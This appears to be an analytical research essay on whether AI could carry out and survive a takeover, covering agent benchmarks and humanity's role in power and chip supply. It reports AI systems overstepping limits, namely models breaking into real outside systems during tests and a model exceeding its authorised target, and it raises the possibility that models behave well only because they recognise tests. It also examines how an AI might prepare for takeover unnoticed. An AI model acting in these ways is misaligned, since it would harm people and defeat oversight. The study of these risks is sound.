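An AI with only one chance to carry out a plan would need a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents' results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. On this model, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% time horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% time horizon of 35 minutes. Its chance of completing a year-long project would be effectively zero. Ord's model is probably too pessimistic about agents that can find and correct their own mistakes. It also treats failures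 as random, whereas GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. METR expects time horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% time horizon.

The November update also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have made AI much better at mathematics and programming by rewarding answers that a computer can check. This method is harder to use for choosing a research direction or planning a takeover, because success in either is difficult to define and may take months to confirm.

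The most important limitation of METR's tasks is that nobody is trying to stop the agent. Most of the older tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying only on automatic checks. The professionals who were timed knew little about each task beforehand, so a "one-week" task is a week's work for a new contractor, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

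### Research tasks and office work

AI companies now publish figures from their own work, which is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models. AIs would need this skill, among others, to keep themselves running without human engineers.

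The 46% figure covers only tasks researchers chose to give to agents. The agents would look better if the researchers kept the hardest work for themselves, and worse if some of the tasks were impossible, and either may have happened. The researchers also decided what was worth doing and whether the result was good enough. A failed step could end a secret campaign, while a failed research task usually wastes some time and computing power.

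OpenAI had announced in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged the ideas and results, and decided whether to scale up a system. The two announcements are consistent, because an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon.

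In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared these company figures with forecasts based on METR's work. Naam estimated that the best models in September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This was 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real research tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

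The comparison isn't exact, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measuring it directly. He also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot, because an agent can't succeed on 80% of its tasks if a quarter of them have no solution. But even if OpenAI's figure were ten times too low, its agents would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about two hours, which is far shorter than a campaign lasting years.

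Epoch AI reached a similar result with tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test is demanding in one respect, since an employee has to be dependable at many kinds of work. But the tasks come from one small research organisation, and an AI could fall short on them while being superhuman at a skill they don't cover, such as finding flaws in software.

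On this evidence, no model had yet reached the level of the remote worker in Karnofsky's argument.

### Running a simulated business

Benchmarks of separate tasks can miss a weakness that appears only when small decisions accumulate. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the money. Each job is easy, but a complete run takes more than 20 million tokens.

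The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run, the model ended with less than it started with. Every model had some runs that failed. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, draw a wrong conclusion and never recover. One decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

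Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, in which the business runs for a simulated year and some suppliers try to cheat. Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model at the time, turned $500 into about $5,500, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. By then, the leading models could keep the business going for a year but were far from running it well. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may do much better.

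Business simulations come closer than most tests to what autonomous operation requires, because the agent's earlier decisions affect its later options and some of the simulated people it deals with are dishonest. But these opponents only try to overcharge the agent and wouldn't shut it down if they discovered what it was doing. Researchers can also restart the test as many times as they are willing to pay for.

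### Persistence without good judgement

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after discounting signs that the systems were real. This is evidence of persistence combined with poor judgement. An agent like that can do serious harm, but it would be bad at carrying out a secret plan, because that depends on noticing when the situation differs from what it expected.

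This kind of recklessness may be easier to correct than a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI tested it without its product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement is large, but a model that scores zero on a limited test may still fail occasionally. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and an agent that millions of people use would then fail often.

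A good score is also hard to interpret. A model might stay within its limits because it has learned to respect them or because it has become better at recognising tests. In Carlsmith's terms, it may have stronger inhibitions or a better estimate of the chance of getting caught. People outside the company can't easily tell which from the score. The difference matters a great deal because a patient AI would behave well on tests for as long as it had to.

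### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Other projects try to connect test results directly to takeover. The website TakeoverBench pairs fictional takeover scenarios with the dangerous capabilities each would require and tracks those capabilities over time. One scenario, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, describes AIs in different jobs that cooperate until people lose control. According to the site, such scenarios "become possible" once AIs have all the capabilities on its list, though it doesn't claim to predict how a takeover would happen.

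This is a useful way to organise the evidence because it makes a scenario's assumptions explicit and lets people check each one separately. But high scores on several tests wouldn't show that one AI could combine the skills in a long operation against opponents, and the top scores may come from different models. The scenario shares Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate with one another, and the site cites his essay as a source. Calling a takeover "possible" also leaves its probability open. A takeover with a one-in-a-million chance of success is possible, but few AIs with anything to lose would attempt it.

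The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded, according to Axios's summary, that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. This fits the results from late 2026, in which agents often failed at an afternoon's research and no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The experts were judging the systems that existed when they wrote the report, which came out in February. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.6 months after that, it grew more than fivefold by November.

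## Why today's AI depends on living people

An AI that succeeded in a long operation would still need electricity and working chips afterwards. The best-known description of an AI's victory, in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), leaves out this need. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" in the same second.

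Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, replied that making the other side lose isn't the same as winning, because both sides can lose. If everyone in a society like ours dropped dead, nobody would run the power stations, and the AI would probably stop too. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI," he wrote, using an abbreviation for transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. His argument has five steps:

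1. AI needs electricity, and people operate and repair the grid that supplies it.
2. Chips wear out, so an AI that wants to last needs new ones.
3. New chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies at each stage and the stages in different parts of the world.
4. Much of the necessary skill is tacit. Engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience.
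5. By killing these people, an AI would destroy the system that keeps it running, which makes no sense if it has long-term goals.

Heninger argues that an AI would be reckless to kill people before making sure that it could do without them, but doesn't rule out that it someday could.

### Who keeps the power on

A power grid must produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. Automatic controls make the small corrections, but people take over when something big fails. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power stations across Texas. Operators cut off power to millions of customers to reduce demand to match the remaining supply. The company that runs the grid later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have taken weeks or months to repair.

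Electricity companies in the United States employ roughly 400,000 people, whose jobs include trimming trees near power lines and replacing failed transformers, which change the voltage. Many other people supply the fuel. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects natural gas to provide around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, and coal to provide nearly half of the supply for AI data centres in China. An AI running in one of these data centres depends on the people who work at gas fields, pipelines, mines and railways. Fuel deliveries matter less in the European Union, where the IEA expects renewable sources to meet about 70% of the demand.

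Data centres themselves need surprisingly few people. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Its engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, because software restarted the job in the other cases. But software can only route work around a broken machine, and someone eventually has to replace it. People also have to maintain the cooling. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* compares the heat from one rack of advanced AI servers to that of 30 gas boilers.

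TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI processors, has more than 80,000 employees. It depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on its chips, and ASML depends on Zeiss, a German company, for the optics. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, and many of the specialised chemicals come from Japan. When TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory in 2023, it blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Even the company that had invented much of the process evidently needed skilled people on site, as well as money and written instructions.

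### How quickly the chips would run out

Heninger estimates that a graphics processing unit lasts about five to seven years. Suppose an AI can't get any new chips, and the ones it has fail at random, with an average life of six years. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−t/6). The table compares this with an average life of 20 years, because some of Heninger's critics think chips can last for decades.

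| Years without new chips | Still working, six-year average life | Still working, 20-year average life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 61% | 86% |
| 6 | 37% | 74% |
| 12 | 14% | 55% |
| 30 | 1% | 22% |

Even on the shorter estimate, the AI would take a little over four years to lose half its chips. If every four years or so it also halved the computing power each copy of itself needs, the number of copies would hardly fall. AI software has often improved faster than that, although the improvements have come from people and machines working with a growing supply of chips.

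Six years may also be too short. Large technology companies write off their servers over about five or six years, but this partly reflects how quickly newer chips make old ones uneconomic. An AI without competitors could keep a chip until it broke, and could run it cool and clean to make it last. In Meta's training run, more than half of the interruptions involved the graphics processing units. If every one of those faults had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips in a year, compared with 15% in the table. Some probably needed only a restart, so the real losses were probably smaller. But this generation of chips is too new for anyone to have run it for decades.

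The formula also assumes that a chip is as likely to fail in its first year as in its tenth. If chips mostly wear out with age, nearly all would survive the early years and then many would fail close together. A working chip also needs a power supply, memory, network cables and a pump to cool it, so the failure of one cheap part can disable several expensive chips. Salvaging parts from other machines would help if the AI had some way to move them.

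### Shortages with everyone at work

The chip and power industries are struggling to keep up with demand even while all their workers are alive. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice what they use now. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) specifies that this projection is based on governments' stated policies. The expansion is already straining grids and disrupting equipment supplies, according to Kitson. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that power production and distribution are barely keeping pace, and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

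In June, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) had given a more detailed list of the bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. A summary of the agency's work, *The IEA Weighs in*, gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The summary forecasts modest growth at existing factories and few new ones, because manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity.

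These delays would be a serious obstacle for an AI that wanted its own power stations and chip factories before a conflict. It would have to wait in the same queues as other buyers, and its orders would be large enough for suppliers to notice. The shortages are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could survive afterwards, because they come from rapid growth, and a world without people would have thousands of idle transformers. Using those transformers would still be difficult, since the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and take special vehicles and cranes to move.

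### How long the power would last

People who debate Heninger's argument online disagree about how long electricity would last without anyone to maintain the supply. Some expect the grid to collapse within days and the generators to stop within about two weeks. Others think some power stations would run for weeks or months. Still others point out that a solar panel can work for 30 years. Much of the disagreement arises because some people are talking about the whole grid and others about a single power station or panel.

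Without people to run it, the whole grid seems more likely to last days than months. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept operators from getting alarms, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon. Utilities have improved their controls since then, but an unattended grid would have no one to trim trees or respond to alarms. Gas and coal power stations would also shut down when their fuel ran out.

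The estimate of weeks or months rests mainly on nuclear and hydroelectric stations. A reactor typically has enough fuel for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. But its safety systems shut it down when something goes wrong, and many reactors shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the grid, so a long unattended run is unlikely. Hydroelectric stations are more likely to keep running because the river keeps supplying them with water, but blocked intakes, worn bearings or faults on the lines could still stop them.

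Solar panels need no fuel and little attention, but the electronics that convert their current and the batteries that store it for the night usually wear out sooner than the panels do. Many household systems also switch off automatically when the grid fails. An electrician could rewire them, but an AI would need some kind of body to do it.

All these estimates assume that nobody is managing the equipment. An AI controlling the grid's computers could disconnect customers who no longer needed power, balance supply and demand, and shut stations down in an orderly way for later use. That might prevent a chain reaction like the one that caused the 2003 blackout, but controlling the computers wouldn't let the AI clear a fallen tree or replace a burnt-out transformer. It is hard to say how much time the AI would gain, because nobody has ever left a national grid to run itself, and the people who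 debate the question rely mostly on general knowledge of how power stations work.

### Keeping a small part running

Heninger's critics object that an AI could let most of the grid fail and maintain only one data centre and its power supply.

The power needed could be quite small. If an AI kept 1,000 chips that each drew two kilowatts, including cooling, it would need two megawatts, or 1/25,000 of the 50 gigawatts planned for the large AI sites. A solar farm with a peak output of about ten megawatts could supply this on average, with batteries for the night. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, and each copy of the AI needed the 10¹⁴ that Karnofsky assumed, the site could run 10,000 copies. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million, but they would face no human opponents.

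Companies are already planning data centres with their own power stations because connecting to the grid takes so long. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States, but they would still depend on outside supplies of gas. Reliable on-site supply also requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, partly because the power demand of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. An AI that chose its own workload could presumably avoid the worst swings.

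In an exchange between two forum participants, one argued that an AI would run out of power within two weeks. The other imagined a very able AI on a single chip, with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, that would scavenge more chips and panels to copy itself. Once the first participant understood that this AI didn't use the grid, he accepted that it could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. That resolved their disagreement about electricity but left open whether machines could do the physical work at all.

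Others are less confident about that work. One thought that even with 10,000 robots of his choice, he would struggle to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips. The reply was that he would inherit the whole planet's existing hardware, so "eventually" could mean centuries. On the figures in the table, even one century is optimistic unless chips last much longer than 20 years or keep better in storage than in use. But the reply does expose a gap in Heninger's argument, because an AI could learn to make chips after people die, as long as it did so before its stock ran out.

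### Could the AI learn the work?

Heninger accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself. But he argues that without testing its skills in practice, the AI couldn't be confident of this and would be risking its whole future. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a skilled trade.

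A reader of the LessWrong copy of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* strongly doubted that people have any knowledge a future AI couldn't recover, as long as the AI knew the knowledge had existed and could perceive and handle objects at least as well as people can. The reader also suggested that the AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or might already have enough automated industry to give it years to learn.

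The strength of this reply depends on when the AI has to learn. Once everyone is dead, failures no longer alert anyone, so the AI can spoil a thousand batches of chips and try again. But if it breaks the only working machine in a factory, it can't replace it, and it can't wait indefinitely while its power supply decays. Heninger's argument is therefore stronger for skills the AI would need in the first few weeks, such as keeping the electricity on, than for making chips.

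### Could it rehearse first?

An AI could avoid the gamble by practising every necessary skill before it attacked. Heninger thinks people would probably notice, because it is much easier to tell whether a superintelligent AI is making chips or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals, which may be very hard. He also says people might ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes (hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves), which he considers obviously dangerous.

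An AI wouldn't have to practice running infrastructure in secret if people were paying for it to do that work. Companies want AI to run factories and power systems because it may do so more cheaply. An AI could gain most of the experience it needed through this ordinary work, so someone who saw it maintaining a grid would learn nothing about its intentions. The IEA reports that AI systems already monitor grids and transformers to prevent unexpected failures.

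This automation has not gone very far yet. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI, and much of their equipment isn't digital enough for software to control. Predicting that a transformer will fail is also very different from replacing it. Heninger's reply holds for now, but it gets weaker with each job that companies automate for their own reasons.

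### Could it keep the workers?

An AI might enslave people with the skills it lacks, or persuade them to help, until it learned to do without them. But Heninger argues that it would need the cooperation of everyone whose skills were essential. These people live in many countries and probably have very different political loyalties, so getting them all to cooperate would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen.

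The LessWrong reader expected that the route to self-sufficiency needing the least time and fewest resources would involve keeping some people alive, perhaps for several generations. This is a serious point about takeover, and whether an AI could rule through human workers is a separate question. But it doesn't defend the scenario Heninger was criticising, in which the AI kills everyone. The AI also couldn't keep only the engineers, because they would need food, medicine and some reason to come to work, and a chip factory depends on suppliers who have suppliers of their own.

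### Would it care about surviving?

Heninger's argument applies only if the AI cares about surviving. He argues that it would, because the scenario he is criticising assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to keep pursuing. He isn't sure that a transformative AI would have long-term goals. His argument wouldn't apply to an AI without them, but such an AI would also have less reason to gather power and kill everyone.

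That answer covers many cases but not all. An AI with a badly specified goal, such as keeping future human-caused warming as low as possible, might achieve it by killing everyone and then have no further need to exist. *One does not simply replace the humans*, another LessWrong post, argues that even an AI indifferent to its own survival might want to stay around, because some people could survive its attack and it would need to check that it had finished. How long it stayed would depend on how certain it wanted to be. Heninger mentions that some people commit murder-suicide and thinks the possibility deserves attention, even if it seems less of a problem than an AI that kills to gain power.

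Dependence on people deters an AI only if the AI understands it, so an AI could also destroy itself by mistake. Another reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, looking for the weakest system that could do enormous harm, imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an experimental agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computers, communications and power to cause a catastrophe, then later needs maintenance that nobody is left to do. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests showed a milder form of the same failure to think through consequences.

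### The problem from the AI's side

Some readers thought Heninger had misunderstood the scenario. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be capable enough to have become independent of people, and would hardly make the obvious and fatal mistake of killing them while it still needed them. The published abstract of Yudkowsky's essay similarly says that an AI's abilities would let it get around human infrastructure easily.

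An AI that plans well would probably see the problem, but it is less certain that it could solve it, because killing people and replacing them are different abilities. A recipe for ruin, if one existed, would need no factories, while the chip industry took decades to build. An AI could therefore become able to kill everyone years before it could operate without them. If it gained both abilities at about the same time, for instance through some radically simpler kind of manufacturing, Heninger's argument would offer little reassurance.

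A reader on the AI Impacts site agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought it was interesting to ask how many more. But he found Heninger's essay unhelpful on this question because it "makes no effort whatsoever" to "think from the AI's perspective". He argued that someone who imagined being the AI, and really wanted to survive, would look for ways around each difficulty. He thought Heninger had overstated the obstacles because he had missed obvious partial solutions.

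The complaint is fair, because Heninger describes what would happen to the present system if its workers vanished and largely leaves out what an AI might do to prepare. It might store energy and spare parts, or cut its own consumption. If it could manage with 1% of its original chips, and chips failed at random with an average life of six years, it would have almost 28 years before it had too few, even without making or repairing any. But it could still stop within a week if a cooling pump failed and it had no way to replace it.

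## What a self-sufficient AI would need, and how soon it could exist

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power supply, industry and robots behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Replacing a cooling pump, for example, takes a robot to install it, a factory to make it and mines to supply the factory. An AI that had all of these would be close to self-sufficient.

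Cotra offered self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. People argue over whether existing models already count as AGI, but it is much harder to argue that these models could run the world's mines and power stations by themselves. Cotra thinks they clearly couldn't.

### Upkeep, copying and growth

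Cotra's definition combines three demands that an AI might meet at different times. One is upkeep, which means repairing and eventually replacing whatever wears out. With hardware like today's, Cotra expects AIs to do this by operating swarms of robots that maintain the power supply, chips and buildings. If chips last six years on average, an AI with a million of them has to make or find about 167,000 replacements every year just to stay the same size.

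Copying means increasing the number of AIs. At first this might need no new hardware, because the AIs could train smaller models to do the same work, fitting more copies on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the buildings to house them and the power stations to run them.

Long-run growth is the hardest requirement. The AIs would have to find substitutes when materials or energy sources ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science far beyond what people know now. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, calculates from US government data that an economy run entirely by machines could double in about a year with today's production methods, once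 it had shifted towards heavy industry. But building the equipment for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the world's remaining oil, so the AIs would need other energy sources after two doublings.

An AI that killed everyone would only need to maintain its existing equipment to survive, and a small site with a large store of spare parts might be enough to do that for decades. An AI could therefore become able to survive human extinction well before it was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

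### Ability and deployment

An AI could have every necessary skill and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose a model can direct robots to build and repair power stations, but electricity companies still use human crews. If everyone died, the model would have few robots to do the work. Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution, but her milestone still depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what AI can do.

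She considers this an advantage because she expects companies to deploy AIs soon after the AIs are capable enough. Once AIs can do every job in their own production, she argues, AI developers, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years. The AI industry isn't heavily regulated and is keen on new technology, and AI companies could try to take over any part of the supply chain that moved too slowly.

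AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes a slower process. Someone first has to turn a model's abilities into a usable product. Early adopters then have to learn to use it well, as programmers did when they moved from casually experimenting with AI-written code to more careful methods. Finally, organisations have to adapt their work to it. Cotra's reasons apply well to AI companies but less well to the rest of the AI production stack, where, for example, an electricity company can't experiment on its grid as freely as a software company can on its code.

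In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for automating an industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. She argues that no major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming far more productive, but they would stand idle if nobody could do farm work. An AI that reached only adequacy still wouldn't be self-sufficient if its chips failed faster than it could make new ones.

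Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, could reach parity a couple of years later, and could reach supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate.

### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects that last part to take much longer. He and Cotra debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

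Lee reasons mainly from how other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose wheeled robots were delivering lunches at George Mason University. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but that still hasn't happened, and Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held the robots back. Waymo's self-driving cars now work too, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless. He estimates that once a humanoid prototype has all of a person's physical abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable humanoids.

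The prototype could also take a long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. If humanoids need an idea nobody has had yet, adding Lee's estimate to Brooks's gives 20 to 40 years.

Both estimates reflect a period when people did nearly all the research. Cotra expects AI to become far more intelligent and to speed up research enormously, which is easier to believe after the AI-assisted proofs of 2026. But engineers still have to build each new robot hand and test it until it wears out. The history of robotics is therefore probably a better guide to future hardware than to the software that controls it.

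### Whether the hands or the brains are to blame

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra thinks bad "brains" are probably a bigger problem than bad bodies. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful. Lee emphasizes the limits of the bodies more. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

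In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn to manipulate objects well, however much investors spend on training them. He points out that researchers have been trying to make robot hands do this for more than 65 years. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, took part of his argument to be that robots lack the sensors to collect the right training data about touch. She had also heard the reply that robot hands might combine several kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the weaknesses of cameras. Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher quoted in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, disagreed with Brooks's essay.

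Having a person control a robot remotely is one way to test whether its body or its AI is limiting it. If a skilled operator can't do a job with the robot, a better AI probably can't either. Businesses seldom use remotely controlled humanoids for ordinary manual work, even though they could hire operators anywhere in the world. This suggests that the robots' bodies are part of the problem, although operators' wages, connection delays and robot prices could also explain it.

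Many jobs may not need very good hands. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for example with bigger knobs. But that would take time, and if humans died out tomorrow, the remaining robots would have to start with equipment designed for human fingers.

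### Humanoids on the market in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast, although research firms' counts differ. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids (Ngo, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, 2026), while IDC counted more than 18,000 (IDC, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026), while IDC counted nearly 25,000, about five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026).

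Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 humanoids shipped from China alone, twice IDC's figure for the country. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. For instance, a Morgan Stanley forecast of 446,000 Chinese humanoids a year by 2030 excludes prototypes and robots that companies make for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

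Relatively few of these robots do industrial work. IDC found that more than 85% of those deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5% in early 2026, which comes to about 4,000 robots in six months. By comparison, factories install about 570,000 ordinary robotic arms a year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues.

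According to the Chinese industry report, humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which covers the same figures, describes manufacturers using them on "trial factory lines".

Humanoid robots vary widely in price. A small one called Bumi sells for 9,998 yuan, or about $1,500, according to the Daily Maverick. UBTech's full-size U1 starts at 119,800 yuan, about $18,000, but TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* reports that it had a cool reception at its launch, and one commenter said it fell far short of the promotional video. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and estimates that mass production could bring it below $100,000. Cheap humanoids are already on sale, but probably none of them could replace a mechanic.

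Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures are some evidence against him, but most buyers so far want a robot for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière give that as a reason not to trust the recent trend, in which production doubled every six months. IDC's forecast of more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030 implies slower growth, with output doubling roughly once a year from 2025.

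### Durability and repair

A human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee worries that a robot might work for a week before an elbow motor wears out and it has to go back to the factory. Shipment figures don't show how common such failures are. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, told the Global Times that building a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* calls robots in the real world "famously brittle" and describes a humanoid that puts balls into a plastic bag very slowly.

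Durability largely determines whether a robot is worth buying. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a capable humanoid would cost $30,000 and do $30 worth of work an hour, nearly around the clock, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. A robot that lasted only one week would earn about $5,000, so its owner would lose about $25,000. But a robot that broke down every week would still be a bargain if a $500 repair could get it working again each time.

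As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose factories start out making 10,000 robots a year and the rate doubles smoothly every year. After *t* years they are making 10,000 × 2^t a year. If each robot lasts *L* years, the working robots are those made in the last *L* years, which comes to 10,000 × 2^t × (1 − 2^(−L)) / ln 2. The table shows how long it takes to reach 30 million working robots, a number chosen to match Cotra's guess that AI still needs tens of millions of people.

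| How long each robot lasts | Years to reach 30 million | Replacements needed each year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Never wears out | 11 | None |
| 5 years | 11 | 6 million |
| 1 year | 12 | 30 million |
| 1 month | 15 | 360 million |
| 1 week | 17 | 1.6 billion |

Poor durability adds only six years because the calculation assumes production can keep doubling without limit. Replacing worn-out robots would mean making 1.6 billion a year, about 17 times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes. Once robots last a year or more, the growth rate matters much more than durability. With robots that never wear out, reaching 30 million takes about 6 years if production doubles every six months and about 20 if it doubles every two years. If robots worked as fast as people but around the clock, about a quarter as many could do the same work, which would shorten the time by two years.

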